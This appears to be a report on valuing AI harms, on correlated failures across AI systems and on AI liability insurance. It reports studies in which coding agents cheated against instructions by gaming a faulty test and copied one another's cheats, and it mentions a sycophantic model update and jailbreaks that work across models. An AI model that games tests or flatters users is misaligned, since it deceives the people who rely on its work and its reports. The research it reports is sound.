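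An analyst could still use the settlement's prices to assess a new system. Suppose the system saves A$50 million a year in staff time but has a 1-in-100 chance each year of wrongly accusing 400,000 people, an average of 4,000 wrongful accusations a year.

| Value of avoiding one wrongful accusation | Expected harm per year | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
| A$1,750 | A$7 million | A$43 million |
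| A$20,000 | A$80 million | −A$30 million |
| A$50,000 | A$200 million | −A$150 million |

All three prices come from the same settlement, and whether the system passes depends on which one the analyst uses. The net benefit is zero at A$12,500, so even an analyst who knew the probability exactly would have to defend a price above or below that figure.

### California's rules on automated decisions

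California's privacy regulator had to put a value on preventing similar harms, because this was an intended benefit of its rules. The draft rules it published in November 2024 would have required businesses to audit their cybersecurity and assess privacy risks, and would have let consumers ask about automated decisions and opt out of some of them.

The California Privacy Protection Agency put a dollar value on one benefit, a reduction in cybercrime, which it estimated at $1.5 billion in the first year and $66.3 billion in 2036. It wrote that the "primary benefits" could not yet be expressed in dollars because privacy is abstract, the data are limited, businesses respond to rules differently, and some benefits take years to appear. It described those benefits in words, listing more control over personal information, less harm from its misuse, more fairness, more efficient businesses, and new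 jobs.

This made the rules on automated decisions look worse than the rest of the package. The cybersecurity audits are mainly meant to prevent cybercrime, whereas the rules on automated decisions mostly address control and discrimination, which the agency did not value in dollars. If the agency had dropped those rules, its estimate of dollar benefits would probably have stayed about the same while the cost to businesses fell, so the totals would have looked better.

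The omitted benefits may be large. The agency cites the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, who argue that the intangible harm from a loss of privacy can be greater than physical harm. The priced benefit is also uncertain, because it grows 44-fold by 2036 and so depends heavily on forecasts for the 2030s.

Business groups criticised the costs and disputed the agency's right to pursue some of the benefits. *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), from CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the agency had "drastically" underestimated the rules' cost, the only economic complaint among its five main concerns. The chamber's argument about automated decisions was mostly legal. It said that voters had told the agency to protect privacy, and that testing software for bias went beyond that. A dollar value for preventing discrimination would not have answered this objection, because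 the chamber thought the agency had no authority to seek that benefit, however large.

The draft would also have banned businesses from processing personal information when the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits. Businesses would therefore have had to make this comparison case by case, although the agency had not managed to put a monetary value on privacy for the state as a whole.

### Does an unpriced harm count as zero?

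A harm without a price adds nothing to the total, but some decision-makers still give it weight. The EU adopted its AI Act although the entry in the benefits table was "Not quantifiable", so legislators must have thought the protection was worth the cost. In Australia, ministers approved Robodebt on the basis of its savings, and the distress it would cause seems to have had no influence.

In January 2026 the EPA, the US environmental regulator, issued a rule limiting nitrogen oxide emissions from gas turbines. It had put a dollar value on the health benefits of such rules for about 30 years, but this time it described them in words instead. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) reports that the EPA's reason was uncertainty about how pollution spreads, how much illness a given amount causes, and how to value early deaths. The EPA still published the costs and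 savings to businesses.

Uncertainty alone is a weak reason to leave out a number. Suppose a pollution rule costs $40 million and its health benefits are worth between $60 million and $600 million. That is a tenfold range, but even the low estimate exceeds the cost. If the agency publishes only the cost and a description of asthma and heart disease, readers can't tell whether the rule is worth its cost.

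The EPA also had a much stronger basis for its estimates than an AI regulator does. Its scientific advisers had supported its methods, while a regulator estimating the harm from biased hiring software may have no accepted figure for how often the bias occurs. Such a regulator can more reasonably say that it doesn't know how large the harm is, though it could still publish a range.

Fraas and colleagues expect the EPA's change to make health less prominent in decisions. The final rule was less strict, but the missing figures may not be the cause, since an administration that wanted weaker rules might also have dropped the figures for that reason. Fraas and colleagues suggest that Congress could have one of its own agencies estimate the effects of major rules, so that the public would see the figures whatever the administration preferred.

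### Should anyone put a price on a right?

Some critics object to pricing rights even when the estimate is good. A price implies that the government may violate a right whenever the gain is large enough, which is what a right is supposed to prevent. Suppose a system gives 10 million taxpayers A$10 each and falsely accuses 1,000 people, at a cost of A$50,000 per accusation. Its net benefit is A$50 million, and would be the same if officials knew that every accusation was false. Prices based on willingness to pay also give more weight to the rights of people with more money.

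Defenders of pricing reply that officials already value rights when they decide how much to spend on protecting them. If A$10 million of extra human checks would prevent 1,000 false accusations, an agency that refuses to pay is acting as if each accusation did less than A$10,000 of harm. Publishing that figure would at least let the people at risk dispute it. But the figure, like Phillips-Robins's implied probabilities, may not reflect anyone's judgement, because the agency may never have considered the accusations.

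The critics are right about systems that break the law or knowingly accuse innocent people, because a large benefit does not make such systems acceptable. But their objection is little help to an agency choosing between two lawful systems that will both make mistakes. Welfare agencies cannot check every case perfectly, so they have to decide how many reviewers to hire. Putting even a rough price on harm lets them compare the cost of another reviewer with the harm that reviewer would prevent.

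Ministers would have had enough reason to reject Robodebt without putting a price on anyone's distress if the proposal to cabinet had stated that averaging gave a different answer from a manual check in 95% of cases, and that government lawyers doubted it was legal.

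## What changes when many AI systems fail together?

Robodebt made the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times because a single rule produced all the debts. Separate organisations can have this problem too if their AI systems share a cause of failure, as with the thousand hospitals in the first section, which all use one model. A hospital that assesses only its own use of the model will miss this risk.

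### How correlation affects the total

Suppose N organisations each run an AI system that has a probability p of failing this year. The expected number of failures is Np, whether or not the failures are connected. With 10,000 systems and a 1% chance of failure, that is 100. Correlation changes how far the actual number is likely to be from 100. If every pair of systems has a correlation of r, where 0 means their failures are unrelated and 1 means they always fail together, the variance of the total is

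Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Np(1 − p) is the variance for independent failures. The bracket adds the effect of the N − 1 other systems that each one might fail alongside. With 10,000 systems, N − 1 is so large that even a tiny correlation has a big effect on the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance:

| Correlation between systems | Expected failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
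| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 315 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 |

A correlation of about 0.1 could arise, for example, if each year there were a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw that disables all 10,000 systems, and about 90 systems failed for unrelated reasons in any other year. A regulator who watched these systems for twenty years would have a 98% chance of seeing only about 90 failures every year.

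Adding more systems reduces the variation in the share that fails, but correlation between failures limits that reduction. If failures are independent, the share of 10,000 systems that fails has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. If the correlation between any two systems' failures is 0.1, the standard deviation stays above 3 percentage points however many systems there are.

### When damage grows faster than failures

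If every failure costs the same, someone who cares only about expected value can ignore whether the systems fail together. At $1 million per failure, the expected loss is $100 million in every row of the table.

The expected loss does change if damage grows faster than the number of failures, for example because repair crews run out and people have nowhere else to go. Suppose n failures cost $10,000 × n², so that a year with 100 failures still costs $100 million. The expected value of n² is the variance plus the square of the mean, so the expected loss is $101 million if failures are independent and about $1.09 billion if the correlation is 0.1.

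Many of Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco asked for help at around the same time on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, and just over 800 cars entered the affected area and stopped 1,593 times.

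A queue can grow quickly once requests exceed the staff's capacity. If each request takes a minute, 70 assistants can handle 70 a minute, so nobody waits long when 60 arrive each minute. If requests rise by only a third, to 80 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute and reaches 600 after an hour.

The damage also spread beyond Waymo's passengers. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and one city employee spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services. An analyst who multiplied the usual cost of one stalled car by 1,593 would have missed most of this harm, and Waymo's low crash rate did not indicate this risk.

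Job applicants can face a similar problem. One mistaken rejection does little harm to an applicant, but the same mistake at every employer can keep them out of work. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Every employer was filling the same job, and some of those applicants were probably unsuited to it, so not all of the agreement was error.

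Correlated failures can lower a company's expected loss if its losses are capped. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets owes $2 million for each failure. If failures are independent, it expects to pay about $200 million a year. With the 1-in-1,000 flaw, it expects to pay about $181 million, because if all 10,000 systems fail it goes bankrupt after paying $1 billion of a $20 billion bill. The expected loss to society is $200 million in both cases, but a developer that counts only its own losses has a slight reason to prefer the shared flaw.

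### Where shared causes come from

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, examine how a single event could lead to thousands of insurance claims involving AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human supervision. They distinguish between single points of failure, shared external triggers, and interactions among agents. Trout has a commercial interest in the subject, as an employee of a company that develops a safety standard for agents, but the distinction is still useful.

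A single point of failure is a component that many systems depend on. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for over 80% of deployments, and that three cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) supply roughly 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* reports that the same three cloud companies receive 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure. If the three model providers split their 80% evenly, two deployments chosen at random would use the same one of these providers about one time in five, and more often if one provider dominated.

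A shared component can cause trouble without going offline. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because the model had started flattering users and reinforcing their delusions. Other shared failures are more abrupt. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the road on 31 March. Some passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026).

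An external trigger can affect many systems at once even if they have no component in common. One court ruling might make hundreds of AI companies liable for a kind of harm they had not expected to pay for, or attackers might find a prompt that gets past the safeguards of nearly every model. The San Francisco power cut involved both an external trigger and a single point of failure, because all the cars depended on the same remote staff.

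Interactions among agents can cause failures even when each agent works well alone. Trout and colleagues compare these failures to bank runs and to stock market crashes in which trading programs react to one another. In an experiment they cite, two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it fake. But they agreed with each other without checking independently, and became overconfident that the system they oversaw was safe. Trout and colleagues think no more than fifty people worldwide study such failures full time.

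They also list several factors that reduce the risk. Each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Companies rebuild much of the technology every few months, which gives a hidden flaw less time to cause damage. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could disrupt nearly all agents, but none has yet caused a major loss.

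Data cited by the venture capital firm a16z gives some support to the point about backups. Of about 1,000 companies, around 85% use OpenAI and 55% use Anthropic, so at least about 40% use both. However, a company that uses one for customer service and the other for programming can't necessarily switch between them in an emergency.

Rapid updates repair flaws but can also introduce them everywhere at once. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Although AI did not cause the outage, it gives an idea of what a shared software failure can cost. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies lost $5.4 billion and expected insurers to cover only $540 million to $1.08 billion of that, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). CIO Dive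 explains that many companies had low policy limits and large deductibles. Fortune (2024) reports another estimate, which put insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion. CrowdStrike offered its customers about $60 million in credits, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

CrowdStrike had about 15% of its market in 2023, but the outage affected every airline in the Fortune 500. Overall market share can therefore understate how much one industry depends on one supplier. The 80% figure covers the whole economy, so an analyst assessing whether hospitals' AI systems might fail together needs to find out which models hospitals use.

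### When backups fail too

Correlation also matters to expected value when one system is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose a hospital uses two models to read each scan, and each misses 1% of tumours. If their errors are independent, both miss the same tumour 1 time in 10,000. With a correlation of r, the chance that both miss it is

p² + rp(1 − p)

If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.1, both models miss about 1 in 900 tumours. At a correlation of 0.56, both miss about 1 in 180, so the second model prevents far fewer missed tumours than the hospital expected.

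*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. The models judged which answer was better in each of 400 pairs. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

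In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine somewhat older models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority vote of independent models with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

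Both papers convert correlation into an equivalent number of independent models, N / [1 + (N − 1)r], which uses the same bracket as the variance formula:

| Models | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Those three plus three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.44 | 1.9 |
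| Those six plus five smaller open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |

Adding the smaller models doubled the equivalent number, but the vote of all eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok together. A hospital should therefore not choose a much worse second model just because it makes different mistakes.

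Better models may also share more of their errors. Kim and colleagues studied 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

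Some comparisons find weaker correlation. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 tasks, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. The result also depends on scoring. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 among models from six companies, which fell to 0.21 under revised scoring. A mistake in an answer key can create false correlation because every model that answers correctly is marked wrong. This affects accurate models most, since they make few real errors, so 0.56 may be too high.

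These tests also measure everyday mistakes, and severe failures might be more correlated than these, or less. The hospital would learn more by running both models on its own past scans and counting the tumours that both miss.

Experiments with software give a more encouraging picture of backups. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write programs to decide when to launch a missile interceptor, and ran the 48 that passed an initial screening on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the cases, compared with about 115 if failures had been independent. But when three programs voted, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of the possible trios had none.

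The experiment repeated one from 1986 in which human programmers' failures also overlapped more than chance would predict, so the problem is not unique to AI. Many of the agents' shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions, which human programmers or other AI agents could also misread.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested voting among programs on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the success rate from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain they would have expected if the programs failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Analysts can reasonably count a backup as a benefit, but they should estimate its value from tests like these and not by multiplying two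 failure rates.

### Agents that copy each other's mistakes

The formulas above assume that each system's chance of failure stays fixed. If agents can see one another's work, a failure by one can make the others more likely to fail, which also raises the expected number of failures. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agent could submit honest code, report the fault, or cheat, against instructions, by writing code to get past the test.

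When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any of their teammates' work. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat listed as accepted in the shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not fully stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Warnings helped much less when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated.

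Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Vaid instructed one agent to always cheat, and 64 were always honest. When the honest agents gave no warnings, cheating among the other 191 rose over three rounds from 11% to 30%, or about 57 agents. In a separate experiment with teams of 256 and an empty record, only 2 of 159 agents cheated. An analyst who applied that rate to the 191 agents would have predicted two or three cheaters, underestimating the expected number of failures about twentyfold, even if every failure did the same amount of harm.

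The result depends heavily on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test, so the study can't show how often such an outbreak would start in a real company. A company that plans to use agents in teams can learn more by testing them in teams, with a few bad examples in the shared record.

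## How do insurers price AI liability?

If a popular AI model has a serious flaw, one insurer could receive claims from thousands of customers in the same year. Insurers call this accumulation risk. Regulators and AI companies can describe such a failure without including it in their cost-benefit totals, but an insurer that covers it has to set a price. Premiums therefore seem like a promising source for the missing cost estimates.

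### From expected loss to premium

Liability insurance pays when a company is legally responsible for harm to someone else. Trout and colleagues propose this formula for pricing it when the harm comes from an AI agent:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of a claim, probability is the chance of a claim each time someone uses the system, and exposure is how many times people use it. Suppose a bank's AI customer-service agent handles 2 million conversations a year, 1 in 100,000 of them leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $20,000.

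| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | 2 million × 1 in 100,000 | 20 |
| Expected loss | 20 × $20,000 | $400,000 |
| Discount for strong safeguards | × 0.8 | $320,000 |
| Surcharge for the financial sector | × 1.5 | $480,000 |
| Loading for accumulation risk | × 1.25 | $600,000 |
| Expenses and profit | ÷ (1 − 0.25) | $800,000 |

The surcharge applies because a mistake in finance can bring in regulators as well as angry customers. The formula has no separate term for expenses such as brokers' commissions and claims staff, so the example combines them with profit. Expenses and profit together make up 25% of the premium, or $200,000.

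The multipliers in the example are invented, but real insurers vary prices by this much in other fields. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25% for companies with excellent cybersecurity, and differences of up to about 40% between nuclear plants, depending on what safety engineers find. They consider accumulation risk the most uncertain part of the price for AI.

### Two policies with the same expected loss

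An insurer needs enough capital to pay its claims in a bad year, and the investors who supply that capital expect a return. The part of the premium that pays for this return is the risk loading, which can be small or very large for the same expected loss.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with an independent 1% chance of losing $100,000 this year. It expects ten losses totaling $1 million. The standard deviation of the total is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $100,000, or about $315,000. To cover a year three standard deviations worse than average, the insurer needs about $0.9 million of capital on top of the expected loss.

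Another insurer covers one company with a 1% chance of losing $100 million. The expected loss is again $1 million. Capital of three standard deviations, about $30 million, would not cover a loss, because the company will lose either nothing or $100 million. The insurer needs close to the full $100 million.

| | 1,000 small risks | One large risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1 million | $1 million |
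| Capital needed | $0.9 million | About $100 million |
| Risk loading at 8% a year | $0.08 million | About $8 million |
| Premium before expenses | About $1.1 million | About $9 million |

If the 1,000 companies all use the same AI model, their losses are no longer independent. Under the formula from the previous section, a correlation of 0.1 between any two companies' losses raises the standard deviation to about $3.2 million. The insurer then needs $9.5 million of capital, and total premiums rise to about $1.8 million.

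Even that could be far too little if the correlation comes from a rare shared flaw like the one in the previous section, which would cost these companies $100 million at once. An insurer that prepares for all but the worst year in 200 would not hold capital for that flaw. To survive it, the insurer would need about as much capital as the insurer with one large risk.

In practice, the loading on a large risk is often smaller than $8 million. A big insurer can use the same capital to cover claims from house fires, shipwrecks and AI failures, because large losses from all three are unlikely in the same year. This works less well if an AI failure would also trigger claims under the insurer's other business policies.

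### Tests in place of claims

An insurer would normally estimate the bank's claim rate from past claims against similar companies. AI agents have produced few claims so far, so Trout and colleagues suggest using performance tests to estimate how often a system fails and red teaming to estimate how badly it can fail.

In a performance test, an evaluator gives the agent realistic tasks and counts its mistakes. Suppose the bank's agent makes a serious error in 10 of 10,000 test conversations, or 1 in 1,000. Most errors never lead to a claim, because the customer doesn't notice or doesn't complain. If 1 error in 100 leads to a claim, the claim rate is 1 in 100,000, as in the example. The test measures only the error rate, so the insurer has to estimate the share of errors that become claims from other data, such as past complaints about bad advice from human staff.

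In red teaming, testers try to make the system do harm. If the worst they can do is extract one customer's address, the insurer can plan for smaller claims than if they can empty accounts. However, criminals may find an attack that the testers missed.

These tests are better than industry-wide claims data in that they measure the current version of the particular system, including its safeguards. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) similarly estimates losses from an agent's observed behaviour, the setting it works in and the customers it could affect.

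But the tests are least informative about the losses that require the most capital. By the rule of three, 10,000 test conversations without a disaster would still be consistent with up to 600 disasters in 2 million real conversations.

Insurers have priced rare disasters from little evidence before. Trout and colleagues report that early nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report of the time estimated once in 20,000 years. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. There was time to test their estimate because reactors change slowly.

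### Why past claims are a poor guide

Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can finish alone doubles about every four months, which is an eightfold increase over a one-year policy. Lawsuits can take years to settle, so an insurer may learn the cost of a failure long after companies have replaced the system that caused it.

Old data can mislead insurers about how often AI incidents will occur. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, estimates that incidents involving the leading AI models doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew 4.5-fold each year. On these figures, an insurer that expected the same number of incidents in 2025 as in 2023 would have predicted a quarter of the actual total, while one that applied the 2023 rate per use would have predicted about five times that total. The underlying data are noisy, and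 the estimate combines very different kinds of incident, but either method could clearly produce large errors.

The cost of an incident is also hard to predict. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, lists amounts from 812 Canadian dollars, for a refund that Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. Allen concludes that any premium based on such a range is a guess. This overstates the problem, because an insurer would not cover a chatbot's mistakes and a developer's use of copyrighted books in one policy at one rate. The range should be narrower within a single type of claim, although insurers still have few cases of each type.

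### Silent coverage and exclusions

Most insurance for AI losses is in policies that don't mention AI, an arrangement called silent coverage. For example, a general liability policy might pay for an injury whether a person or a program caused it, and its price may not account for the program. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent coverage.

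*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line could pass a whole run of defective products before anyone notices, leaving the insurer with thousands of identical claims instead of one.

Insurers are now writing exclusions, which are clauses that remove a kind of loss from cover. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three:

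| Form | Losses it excludes when they arise from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes harms such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI broadly, as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. This definition covers both a chatbot that writes advertisements and an agent that moves money, although their risks are very different. According to Allen, Verisk confirmed in July that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

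Some insurers have written their own AI exclusions. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Allen points out that a company could lose its cover because the person suing it says AI played a part, even if that is false.

Allen reports that more than 60 insurers have filed for AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. A filing gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, but some insurers may never use it. AIG, for instance, has said it has no current plans to. Phillips (2026) notes in *The Cyber Insurance Industry’s AI Blind Spot* that not all of the insurers have put their exclusions into effect. Jergler's article suggests that nobody will know how widely insurers use them until customers renew their policies.

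Insurers are responding mostly to losses they fear, since they have paid out little so far. Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that in October the head of the insurance broker Marsh referred to "very limited claim activity to date" and warned that broad exclusions could cause confusion. Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in keeping exclusions narrow. Allen cites an estimate of about 800 consumer lawsuits over AI against American businesses in 2025, up 140% in a year, and some of these may lead to insurance claims.

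### The new AI policies

Other insurers have started to cover AI explicitly. Allen describes several of the new policies, and Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes one that goes on sale in January 2027.

| Seller | What the policy covers |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system performing worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output and breaches of regulations |
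| Testudo | Lawsuits against companies that use generative AI |
| Cowbell | An "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authority or giving unsafe output |

Insurers are also changing existing policies. *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the insurer Beazley will cover companies that voluntarily shut down an AI system. If the cover replaces lost income, it could prevent some harm by giving insured companies less reason to keep a faulty system running.

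Cowbell's policy is for small and medium-sized businesses. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes one of the company's examples, in which a bookkeeping agent files clients' tax returns with outdated rates and the clients sue over the penalties. To assess an applicant, Cowbell looks at how well the business monitors its AI, how much authority the AI has, and what rules govern its use. These factors correspond roughly to the "system features" in the premium formula.

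Policy limits, the most an insurer will pay, remain low. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. Prices are harder to find. The reports on Cowbell's launch give neither a price nor a limit, and Trout and colleagues say only that the new policies are expensive and in short supply. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers that Allen cites, more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% extra to add generative AI to their cover. That shows demand, but 10% of an existing premium may be much less than an insurer needs to charge.

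The largest developers need far more cover than this market offers. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, which is a fifth the size of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not pay for the whole settlement, and that the company warned investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

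Developers also pass much of the risk to their customers. Allen notes that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims. A company that pays OpenAI $200,000 a year and loses $10 million because of a faulty answer could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI, and would have to cover the other $9.8 million itself or through its own insurance.

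### Can insurers make AI safer?

Premiums could help prevent losses as well as pay for them. If a company's premium fell when it added a safeguard, the company would have a reason to add one before anybody got hurt. Supporters of insurance as a form of regulation hope for this effect, and much of their disagreement with sceptics is about what happened when insurers tried this approach with cybersecurity.

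In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that cyber insurance mostly failed. Insurers lacked data because companies kept many attacks secret, and the data they did have went out of date as hackers changed their methods. Insurers relied on questionnaires that could miss important details. A company might truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Because insurers couldn't measure security well, most based their prices on a company's revenue and industry.

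Premiums that depend only on revenue discourage spending on safety. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $100,000 a year and would save its insurer $200,000 in claims. The company would pay for the safeguard and the insurer would keep the savings, so the company would do better to skip it.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same for AI, where few insurers have the expertise to check a system properly. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they add that brokers and customers press insurers to keep checks light, and that an insurer that requires demanding tests risks losing business to one that doesn't. They make an exception for risks such as driverless car crashes, which are frequent and hard to hide.

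Trout and colleagues accept much of this history but think AI insurers can avoid repeating it. They predict that large companies will be able to buy AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry shares data on incidents, agrees on standards and policy wording, and tests systems regularly. That would be at least 20 times today's $50 million. At least 14 of the 37 authors work for insurers, insurance brokers or AIUC, all of which would gain from a larger market.

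The best evidence Trout and colleagues offer that insurers can reduce harm comes from cybersecurity. When ransomware attacks surged in 2020, the gap between the insurers with the lowest and highest claims as a share of premiums widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. Trout and colleagues attribute part of this to better checks and advice, but some insurers may also have chosen safer customers, which would move losses to competitors without preventing any. A German survey is more persuasive. It found that cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses, compared with 250% across the economy. But businesses that took security more seriously may have been more likely to buy insurance.

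The record so far supports the sceptics' account of how insurers behave without outside intervention, and Trout and colleagues themselves say that competition discourages insurers from sharing data. Their plan could still work for frequent, moderate losses, because tests can measure those before claims arrive. It is much less likely to produce accurate prices for rare disasters.

Allen worries instead that insurers will slow the adoption of AI by refusing to cover it. He argues that they have become the most important regulators of AI in American business, mostly by withdrawing coverage. In earlier cases, such as car and workplace insurance, insurers eventually covered customers who met certain conditions, but many are reserving the right to offer no coverage for AI. Allen thinks many companies will treat an uninsurable use of AI almost as if it were illegal.

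Insurance exclusions for AI may slow its adoption, but so far this is more a forecast than an observed effect. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the leading AI models grew by over 300% in 2025, when most policies did not yet exclude AI. Any slowdown should appear as companies renew their policies. The insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom Allen quotes, consider such fears exaggerated because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a separate market for AI insurance is likely to develop, as it did for cyberattacks. Allen replies that better data and standards would bring that market years sooner.

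Slower adoption is not always a loss. Some uses of AI are profitable only because other people would bear the cost of a rare failure, and a company that can't find insurance may reconsider them. But an insurer compares premiums with its own payouts and has no reason to count benefits to society, so it can also refuse to cover worthwhile uses.

All three groups want better data on incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff want the government to require companies to report harms and to test and audit their systems, without waiting for insurers to demand it. Allen would start with a voluntary, anonymous database and make reporting compulsory for severe incidents. Either proposal would help insurers price common failures, whether or not it made them good regulators.

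### What a premium leaves out

A premium reflects only the losses that the policy covers. Trout and colleagues advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, such as an outage or a defect that affects all its users. This is sensible for an insurer that needs to stay solvent, but the premium then leaves out the correlated failures that make AI's worst years so much worse than its average ones. The exclusion may also be hard to apply, because an investigator without detailed logs often can't tell whether the model or the customer's settings caused a mistake.

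The definition of an "event" can matter as much as an exclusion. Suppose one faulty model causes 1,000 losses of $20,000 each, and the customer's policy pays up to $5 million per event after the customer covers the first $25,000. If the losses count as a single event, the insurer pays $5 million. If they count as 1,000 events, it pays nothing, because each loss is below $25,000.

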